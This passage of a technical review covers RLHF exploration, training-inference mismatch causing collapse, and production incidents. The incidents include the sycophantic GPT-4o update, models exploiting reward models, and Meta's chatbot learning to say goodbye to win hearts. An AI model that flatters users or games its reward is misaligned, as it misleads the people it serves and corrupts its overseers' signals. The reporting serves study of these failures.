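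The bonus may also fail to encourage exploration. Under a KL penalty, the maximum of $J$ for a prompt is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, and a small increase in a response's score raises this maximum in proportion to the response's probability under the policy that attains it. The bonus therefore adds most to the maximum when it goes to responses that policy already favours, and almost nothing when it goes to a response with a probability of one in 38,000. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses can fail to encourage exploration under a KL penalty, and proposes a condition that a bonus must meet to favour rarely sampled responses.

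*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that earlier optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they choose pairs of responses to compare. Its algorithm instead chooses comparisons to reduce uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds and only polynomially in the other quantities, including the reward range. The regret proof assumes a fixed set of responses and no prompts.

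In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained Gemma language models with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, models the uncertainty of the reward, and chooses comparisons that should be informative. It also adds a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion with the ordinary method, a 1,000-fold gain. The measured tenfold gain reflects both exploration and labelling the current policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues found that such labelling helps considerably even without an exploration bonus.

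Other tests of choosing comparisons by uncertainty have been less successful. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement were no better than random ones and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the ensemble members shared one pretrained model. Afrin and Shihab also tried selecting comparisons by disagreement, but they used three training runs per method, too few to show whether it helped.

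### When to be cautious and when to explore

The choice between penalising and exploring uncertain rewards depends mainly on whether raters will judge the uncertain responses before anyone relies on them. If the labels are fixed, a mistaken high score stays in the reward model, and the policy can exploit it for the rest of training. Penalising uncertainty is then the better choice, together with a KL penalty for errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. If labelling continues, exploration is more useful, especially early on, when many good responses may have scores that are too low.

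A developer can use the same reward model both to explore uncertain rewards and to penalise them, by adding a bonus for uncertainty when choosing responses for raters and subtracting a penalty for it when training the version for release. A poor uncertainty estimate does less damage when choosing responses, where it wastes labels, than in training for release, where it leaves overrated responses without a penalty. Exploration is riskier when an agent's actions have real effects, such as sending messages or changing files, because an uncertain action may do harm before anyone has labelled it.

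Both approaches can miss errors that all ensemble members share. If every member wrongly gives a confident tone the same high reward, that tone receives no penalty and raters see no extra examples of it. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen responses from the current policy can reveal such an error if the raters do not share it.

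## Experiments on collapse when samples come from a different policy

Even with an accurate reward, a run can collapse if its samples come from a policy slightly different from the one being updated. This can also happen with GRPO and REINFORCE, although they avoid the divergence in value learning described earlier.

### How fresh samples come from another policy

The training-inference mismatch starts with rounding. An inference engine such as vLLM samples responses one token at a time, while the training program processes whole responses in parallel. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round after each step, so they compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

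In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can cause a much larger difference. Such a model scores its many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only the few that rank highest. If two experts nearly tie, a rounding error can change which one is picked, and that changes the input to every later layer. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one program assigns a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001. The importance ratio is then about 900 or 1/900, depending on which program sampled the token.

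Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In a model without experts, the differences were small enough for rounding to explain. A mixture-of-experts model also had a heavy tail of large differences, which grew heavier as the two programs selected different experts at more layers.

Delay also makes the two policies differ, because samples generated before the latest updates come from an older version of the model. This would happen even if both programs calculated probabilities identically.

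### Effective sample size

In principle, weighting each response by its importance ratio $w$, the product of its tokens' ratios, corrects for all of this and gives an unbiased estimate of the update. The cost is that a few responses may dominate the batch. The effective sample size measures how much information remains:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the batch of 100 is equivalent to about four equally weighted responses. The weights average 1 over many samples, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly $n$ divided by the average of $w^2$. That average is the square of the coverage coefficient, computed with the sampling policy in place of the reward model's training data.

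A mismatch between the policies matters more for long responses because the per-token averages multiply. Suppose the token ratios are independent and their squares average 1.01, so a typical ratio is about 10% away from 1. Over 1,000 tokens, the average of $w^2$ is then $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so it takes about 21,000 responses to provide as much information as one from the current policy. If the squared ratios average 1.001 instead, the average of $w^2$ is only 2.7, and a batch of 1,024 responses provides as much information as about 380 from the current policy. But over 8,000 tokens, the same per-token average makes the average of $w^2$ about 3,000.

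Real ratios are less evenly spread. In a mixture-of-experts model that had gone through reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues found that the squared ratio of a single token averaged more than 20, mostly because of a few extreme tokens. Exact correction would reduce a batch's effective sample size to about a twentieth of its token count, even without multiplying ratios together.

Li and Liu (2025) describe the resulting dilemma, in which ignoring the mismatch biases the update, but correcting for it can add enough variance to stop learning. A common compromise weights each token by its own ratio alone. This avoids multiplying the ratios together, but it leaves out how likely the current policy was to write the preceding text.

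### What clipping, truncation and masking give up

Li and colleagues bound the error that this compromise causes. The token-level objective predicts how much the true reward will rise, and the bound limits how wrong that prediction can be. Let $v$ be the largest difference between the two policies at any token, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal. By token $t$, up to $(t-1)v$ of the probability may have shifted to different preceding text, and the predicted gain at that token can be off by up to $4v$ times that shift. Adding this up over $T$ tokens gives the classical bound:

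$$\text{error} \le 2T(T-1)v^2.$$

For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds, the best of which grows in proportion to the response length $T$. In an example with additional limits on how much the policies differ, it gives 4.1. That is 400 times smaller, but still too large to be of much use, because no policy can gain more than 1. With the same limits, the bound would drop below 1 only for responses shorter than 1,000 tokens.

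These bounds all depend on the largest difference at any token the policy could reach, so a small average difference is not enough. The usual remedies handle extreme tokens in different ways.

PPO does not clip corrections to tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 900 keeps its full weight, even though the ratio may result from numerical error. In experiments by Li and colleagues with Qwen3-8B-Base, training was less stable with clipping than with token-level importance weights alone.

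Truncation caps each ratio at a constant such as 3, which lowers variance but adds some bias. A fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are ten times the sampler's. If the trainer gives the token a probability of 10%, the ratio is 9.1, but if it gives 99%, the ratio is only 1.09. A cap of 3 changes only the first ratio, although the trainer and sampler disagree equally about the odds in both cases. Yu and colleagues cap the disagreement in odds instead. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. The cap needed a lower limit. Without one, the method truncated rounding errors in stored probabilities, and the average score fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

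Token masking drops extreme tokens from the update, which prevents a single token from producing a huge gradient. But the two policies differ as much as before, and the update still includes the tokens that follow a masked one.

Li and colleagues propose trust region masking, which discards a whole response if any token's KL divergence exceeds a threshold. Longer responses are more likely to be discarded. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, masking removes about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones. The method's theoretical guarantee holds only if no text the policy could produce violates the threshold, in which case the mask removes nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend treating an acceptance rate below 70% as a sign that the guarantee does not apply.

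In their runs, masking responses with a maximum divergence above 0.05 nats kept training stable, as did masking those with an average divergence above 0.001. Training failed when either threshold was doubled on its own, but using both doubled thresholds together kept it stable. A threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the value in their theoretical example, so the bound does not explain why masking worked.

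*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method between token masking and sequence masking. Each response has a divergence budget, which earlier tokens use up. The method masks a token's update if it would move the policy further from the sampler and the token's own divergence exceeds the remaining budget.

### Runs that collapsed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem by reporting four failed GRPO runs at ByteDance, which trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools while solving problems, with 1,024 responses per step. Gradients exploded after a period of steady learning, and the standard fixes did not help. Two of the runs made several updates per batch and the others only one, yet all four failed, which suggested that stale samples were not the main cause. Liu and colleagues have since revised their account so that each claim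 covers only the runs that support it.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides stronger evidence by comparing vLLM with a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so the samples were not stale. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With the matching sampler, the reward rose to 0.75 and the competition score to 0.53. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with the matching sampler.

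The next experiment trained the smaller model with GRPO, using four updates per batch. The trainer can either recalculate the old probabilities for the importance ratio or use those the sampler recorded. Recalculating them makes every ratio start at 1, which hides the mismatch between sampler and trainer. With recalculated probabilities, training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With the matching sampler, it remained around 0.93. Runs with two other random seeds supported the same conclusion.

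Recording the right probabilities was not enough because the trainer still calculated the gradient. In a short test on grade-school mathematics, the update moved the probability of 17.3% of tokens in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using the matching sampler. Combining truncated token ratios with sequence masking came close to the matching sampler's results, but the researchers had those results to compare against when identifying which combination worked.

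*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, attributes collapse to one or a few tokens in a response. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, while the two typically differed by about 0.001 on the other tokens. Averaging over the response hides this mismatch. If the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's is 1/40 for one token in a 1,000-token response, the geometric mean of these ratios falls by only 0.4%. Existing corrections delayed collapse by a few steps. As more responses contained such a token, gradients grew and outputs became more random. This correlation comes from training logs, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison of samplers.

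A cap on large ratios does not change the update for a token whose ratio is 1/40. That update is already small, but later tokens follow text to which the trainer assigns low probability, and their own ratios don't reflect this.

### Mismatch as a numerical fault

If rounding causes the disagreement, rounding less should reduce it. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two 16-bit number formats. BF16, the usual choice for training, covers a wider range of values, but FP16 is more precise. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

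To test the effect on training, they selected 1,460 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them.

| Format and method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% or 84%, depending on the training software | collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with truncated token ratios | 82% or 88% | collapsed later |
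| BF16, GRPO with sequence masking | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16, plain policy gradient with importance ratios | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Training in BF16 while sampling with 32-bit numbers also prevented collapse, but made sampling almost three times slower. FP16 improved stability or learning speed in runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model from another family. The last of these had become unstable after about 150 steps in BF16.

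However, raising the precision in only one program can fail. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a run that rewarded a small model for giving short answers. The run should have converged within a few steps, but it did not with the trainer's default 32-bit precision.

For mixture-of-experts models, another option is routing replay, which makes the choice of experts consistent between sampling and training. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, examine this method and show that the token-level objective approximates the true one well only if both the numerical mismatch and the staleness are small. Fixing the mismatch would therefore not remove the effect of staleness.

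### Mismatch that grows during training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the software alone does not determine the size of the mismatch. In their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, the software stayed the same while the weights changed, and the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, as accuracy collapsed. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small.

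Zhang and colleagues think that lowering the learning rate tenfold does more than make the run take ten times as long to fail, which would put the collapse near step 3,000. They think so because the slow run made a sudden jump around step 1,500 that the fast run never showed. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights to regions where small numerical differences have larger effects, but they leave the question open.

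Starting with a low learning rate wastes the early part of a run, when large updates are safe. Their scheduler therefore times its cuts by when average response length surges. In both models they tested, length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The scheduler halves the learning rate at intervals 1.8 times as long as the time to that surge, until the rate reaches a tenth of its original value. The first cut came at step 204 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 160 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Both runs stayed stable and reached higher peak accuracy than with a constant learning rate.

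Training collapsed slightly later with a quarter of the questions, and therefore four times as many passes over each, than with the full set. The amount of data did not determine when training failed, so a schedule based on passes through the data would have reduced the learning rate at the wrong time.

### Improving the policy that people use

Users interact with the model through the inference engine, so an update that helps only in the trainer is useless to them. Suppose the new weights score 0.52 in the trainer, up from 0.50, but only 0.49 in the sampler. The trainer records progress while the product gets worse. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, make improvement in the sampler the objective. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in the trainer after update $k$, $\mu_k$ the same weights in the sampler and $J$ the expected reward, then

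$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k)\big] + \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big].$$

Training with truncated importance ratios targets the first bracket. The method estimates the second by loading the new weights into the sampler and generating answers to validation questions. If the trainer assigns good answers clearly more probability than the sampler does, or bad answers clearly less, the method restores the previous weights because the gain may not carry over to the sampler.

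Liang and colleagues tested the new method with samplers that used 8-bit numbers, which makes the mismatch unusually large. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% with the new method, compared with 64.4% for GRPO, 63.4% with masking and 65.7% with a decaying learning rate. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 54.0%, compared with 50.9%, 51.7% and 52.2% for the same three alternatives. These differences are modest. A clearer advantage is that only the new method avoided a sharp decline when training continued, although its acceptance test is an approximation and does not guarantee improvement.

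### Learning from old samples

Samples from a much older policy can still be useful for training. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates on each large batch instead of the usual four. With normal clipping, training was stable but reached lower accuracy, because clipping removed much of the useful signal. When they widened the allowed range of ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

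They traced the collapse to responses with a negative advantage. Repeated updates on the same batch had made some tokens in these responses extremely unlikely, with ratios below about 0.0001. Masking those tokens did not help, but masking the tokens after them did. The later tokens had normal ratios, so they still produced sizeable updates even though the current policy would almost never write the text leading up to them.

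Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide range and drops any negative-advantage response that contains such a token. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 4,096 updates, using each run's best checkpoint:

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates | Hours, first and last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7, 18.6 |
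| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7, 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5, 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2, 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9, 51.3 |

Stale samples can lower accuracy, and the largest time saving came with a loss of two points. Fresh samples still matter, since using a single batch for all 4,096 updates lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0% to 45.7%.

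Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid importance weights altogether. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the sampling policy $\mu$ as the reference. Taking logarithms gives the value that $\beta \log(\pi/\mu)$ should have for each response, and training minimises the squared difference:

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right),$$

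where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt. If $\hat V$ is accurate, the same policy minimises this loss whichever policy supplied the responses. The ratio is now a quantity to fit instead of a weight, so a ratio of 1,000 enters as a logarithm of 6.9 and does not multiply the response's influence by 1,000.

In three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, this method outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics while refreshing the sampler only every 50 updates, whereas the GRPO samples were at most one update old. A 14-billion-parameter coding model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000. Its samples were up to about 400 updates old in the first round. The coding comparison is less reliable because Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score and reported the best of four checkpoints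 for their own model.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

The runs with the matching sampler are the cleanest test of whether mismatch causes collapse or is only a symptom of it. They used the same algorithm and settings as the runs that collapsed, yet remained stable. If unstable optimisation alone had driven the weights into a bad region, these runs should have collapsed too. Numerical mismatch was therefore necessary for collapse in those experiments, and four updates per batch were harmless without it.

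This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that mismatch grows during training. A small disagreement between the programs can distort updates, and the distorted updates can change the weights in ways that make the programs disagree more. Making the probabilities identical prevents this process from starting, and smaller updates can keep the mismatch from growing.

The evidence conflicts on how much changing numerical precision helps. FP16 prevented collapse in Qi and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and colleagues write that changes in precision were not enough in their ablation. FP16 leaves a small mismatch, so it might only delay collapse in some settings. Long runs that vary both precision and learning rate would show whether it only delays collapse.

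The corrections also rank differently across experiments. Qi and colleagues found that training was stable with sequence masking but failed with truncated token ratios. For Zhang and colleagues, truncated token ratios were the only correction that prevented collapse. With 8-bit sampling, both masking and a decaying learning rate eventually failed. Success with one model and software setup is therefore weak evidence that a correction will work with another.

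Liang and colleagues also tested whether their method worked simply by making fewer updates. A control run that rejected updates at random still collapsed, even though it rejected 67% of them, compared with 53.5% for the acceptance test over the same period. Checking the sampler therefore helps identify which updates to reject. The control does not rule out the learning-rate explanation, because the updates it accepted were full size.

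The results with old samples show that distance from the sampling policy does not by itself cause collapse. Both methods used vLLM, so they also tolerated some numerical mismatch. The results do not contradict Zheng and colleagues, whose approximation concerns the usual token-level objective. Tian and colleagues remove responses for which that objective is badly wrong, and Ritter and colleagues replace it. The harmful pattern in Tian and colleagues' stale samples resembles the one in *LongCat-Next*, where the trainer assigns one token a very low probability but still learns from the text after it. Masking only the tokens after the unlikely one, in a run with fresh samples and a large numerical mismatch, would test whether both collapses happen in the same way.

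### Noisy rewards remain untested

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics or coding tasks with automatic checkers, and the run that rewarded short answers also had an exact reward. Using exact rewards isolates the effect of sampling from a different policy. None of the experiments combined that shift with a learned or deliberately noisy reward.

A simple calculation suggests that the two problems would compound. Suppose each reward contains independent noise with variance $s^2$. In an average over $n$ responses with importance weights, the noise has variance

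$$\frac{s^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{n},$$

so the factor that reduces the effective sample size also magnifies reward noise. At 1,000 tokens with an average squared ratio of 1.001, the variance is 2.7 times as large as it would be with samples from the current policy. Truncating the weights would limit this increase, but neither truncation nor exact weighting would correct a reward model that consistently overrates the policy's new responses.

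## What has been observed in production training and deployed models

Production runs combine conditions that most experiments study separately. Rewards come at once from reward models, checkers and users' reactions, agents read text that tools return, and each released model influences the data for the next one. The evidence comes mostly from developers' own blog posts and technical reports, which rarely include the underlying data.

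### Extreme ratios after tool calls

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes a problem in long training runs for agents that use tools. The team tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log ratio between two policies' probabilities, separately for tokens written after a tool call and tokens in text-only contexts. This figure grew steadily for tokens after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. Average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence looked normal throughout.

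Averages can easily hide such a change. Suppose one token in 10,000 acquires an importance ratio of 100 and the rest stay at 1. The average log ratio rises by less than 0.0005, but the average squared ratio doubles, which roughly halves the effective sample size. The 95th percentile wouldn't reveal this change either, because it doesn't reflect how extreme the top 5% of tokens are. For the same reason, it wouldn't reveal the one or two bad tokens per response in *LongCat-Next*. The growth that Microsoft reports must have affected at least 5% of tokens after tool calls, not just a few outliers.

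Microsoft's explanation starts from the text that a tool returns, such as a search result or an error message. The policy did not write this text, which can lead it into contexts it would rarely reach by itself. There, Microsoft argues, the reference policy gives low probability to what the agent writes next. As training continues, more of the samples come from such contexts. The post gives the variance of the update as proportional to

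$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $a$ the next token and $s$ the text so far. A few tokens with a tiny $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ could then dominate an update.

The formula does not apply to PPO or GRPO, whose importance ratio divides the current policy's probability by the sampling policy's. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under the current policy, 0.48 under the sampling policy and 0.001 under the reference policy. The importance ratio is 1.04 and does not depend on the reference policy. The current policy's probability is 500 times the reference policy's, but this ratio matters only through the KL penalty, which uses its logarithm, 6.2. With β at 0.05, that adds a penalty of 0.31, which is noticeable but has a far smaller effect than a weight of 500 would.

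A modified version of the mechanism might still be right, though Microsoft's post does not test it. If unfamiliar tool output widens the gap between the probabilities that the sampler and the trainer assign to the next token, the true importance ratios would also spread out after tool calls. The four failed ByteDance runs described earlier also involved tools.

Microsoft's post describes a small reproduction, with an open-weight model trained in a loop with tools. Extreme ratios again appeared first after tool calls, and restricting what the tools could return suppressed them. This is good evidence that tool output was involved, but it doesn't show how. One mundane possibility is that the training loss included the tool's words, which a developer should mask out. The post does not mention masking. Microsoft calls the experiments short and limited in scale. Its figures show the ratios spreading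 and the effective sample size falling, but no collapse afterwards.

### When to introduce preference rewards

A month later, the same Microsoft researcher described a second problem in *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale* (Challapally, 2026). Average reward rose steadily while agents became less robust and failed more often on long tasks. The team did not notice for two weeks because the dashboards looked healthy. Rewarding randomness kept the policy's choices varied, but training still reinforced the wrong behaviour.

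The remedy divided the reward into two parts. For the first 30% of training, the policy received only rewards that a program could check, such as correct tool syntax. Rewards based on evaluators' preferences about tool choice or response quality were then phased in linearly. A 10% warm-up was too short to prevent early specialisation, and a 50% warm-up wasted time on skills the policy had already mastered. The remedy also included a KL penalty that switched on whenever entropy fell below a set level.

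Delaying a reward also reduces the total training on it. If the preference weight reaches full strength only at the end of the run, warm-ups of 10%, 30% and 50% give 45%, 35% and 25% of the exposure that full weight throughout would give. The benefit may come from introducing preferences later or from using them less. Challapally reports no run that separates these two explanations, and the post's charts are illustrative reproductions, not production data.

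*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. It used preference rewards only in the last 400, because training on them for longer could teach the model to exploit the reward model. In one plotted run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, a case of overoptimisation to which stopping early was a sensible response.

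NVIDIA chose the opposite order. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes about 800 steps of training against a reward model, followed by stages on checkable tasks. Moving one of those later stages, instruction following, ahead of the reward-model stage gave much worse results. The two companies trained different systems, so neither order is necessarily wrong. NVIDIA also found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often caused instability or even collapse, so it drew the prompts for the reward-model stage from that data. It removed mathematics prompts from this stage because they lowered the score on a competition benchmark by 2%. Larger reward models, with up to 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better.

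Even with these precautions, the preference stage made an 8-billion-parameter model much worse at following explicit instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66.3 to 45.5, while its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of general response quality, rose from 71.7 to 89.9. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the fall to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict compliance on prompts similar to IFEval's. The next stage, which rewarded compliance directly, brought large gains on IFEval.

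### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

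The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough for this. Suppose an agreeable style scores 0.05 lower than a candid one on the main reward but 0.2 higher on predicted thumbs-up. With β at 0.05 and no weight on the thumbs, training cuts the odds of the agreeable style to about a third. If the thumbs-up score gets a weight of 0.5, the net advantage is +0.05 and training multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

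Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

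The user trials suggest that the poor proxy was a larger problem than distribution shift, because trial users approved of the new responses. If the reward had failed only because its data came from older, less flattering models, users should have disliked these responses, and fresh ratings would have corrected the score. Collecting more thumbs-up data on the new model might well have reinforced the sycophancy. The trials could not reveal the fault because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

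Distribution shift probably contributed in two ways. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them after a week, and a brief trial would not show this. The longer post adds that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. This change in prompts made excessive agreement more harmful, and the release tests did not account for it. Neither post compares the reward's accuracy on old and new responses, which would directly test whether changes in the policy itself contributed.

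Most of the changes OpenAI announced were to its release process. The company promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before deployment, give hands-on testing more weight and consider an opt-in trial phase. In training, it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy.

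### What happens when users' reactions become the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart emoji. Users mark only about 0.1% of responses this way. The team added this reward, at three weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users then talked to the resulting models in a randomised trial, with at least a million prompts for each model.

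| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model worked as intended. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten earlier models, and optimising it did produce more hearts, so in that sense the reward remained valid as the policy changed. The damage came from qualities that hearts do not measure. The 16% fall in helpfulness is only an estimate, because the helpfulness score also comes from a reward model.

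In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often close a friendly conversation with one. The policy learned to say goodbye more often, including in conversations that were not ending and sometimes turn after turn, where the labelled data offered little guidance. This is distribution shift, because a pattern that held for old responses stopped making sense for new ones. But the extra goodbyes explain little of the overall 28% increase. If each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would account for about 7% of it. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone.

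### A failed release and ageing reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, documents 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed them in a cycle much like iterated RLHF, using feedback from both users and annotators. After the public launch, it tested eight versions in week-long randomised trials.

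The failure was version 12, whose responses the reward model preferred to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. On internal testers' conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. With real users, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%, and a measure of how many engaged was practically unchanged. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team wanted to raise engagement, so a reward that rose while engagement fell is a clear case of overoptimisation, even though engagement is not the same as quality.

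The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The next three versions stayed below that limit and engagement improved again. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix to reduce emoji use, so the limit may explain only part of the improvement. The 65% figure is also based on a single failure.

The same report contains an unusually direct measurement of how quickly reward models age. The team tested four successive reward models on comparisons from four periods in 2024. Each reward model had learned from all the data available up to its date. The table gives accuracy on stored conversations, where guessing would score 50%:

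| Reward model's latest data | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy dropped by 11 to 16 points on the next batch, and new data restored it. On live conversations with annotators, the September model scored 60.8% on its own period but was close to chance on later ones, at 50% to 51.3%.

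A reversal in people's preferences is unlikely to be the cause. Training on later labels did not lower accuracy on the September test, as it should have if those labels had contradicted earlier ones. Changes in the responses, prompts or annotation questions could all have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using the table. Part of the gap may also come from something specific to each batch, such as which annotators took part, because the tests on the diagonal come from the same batches as the training data.

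Nie and colleagues isolated one of these factors, the age of the prompts, in a randomised trial. They trained two policies from the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement among active users and 1.6% higher on the measure of how many users engaged. In a chat, the prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, so prompts go out of date as the policy changes, even if users behave as before.

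### Quirks that pass from one model to the next

Feedback between model generations can also spread an unwanted habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a growing tendency in the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times the rate per response elsewhere.

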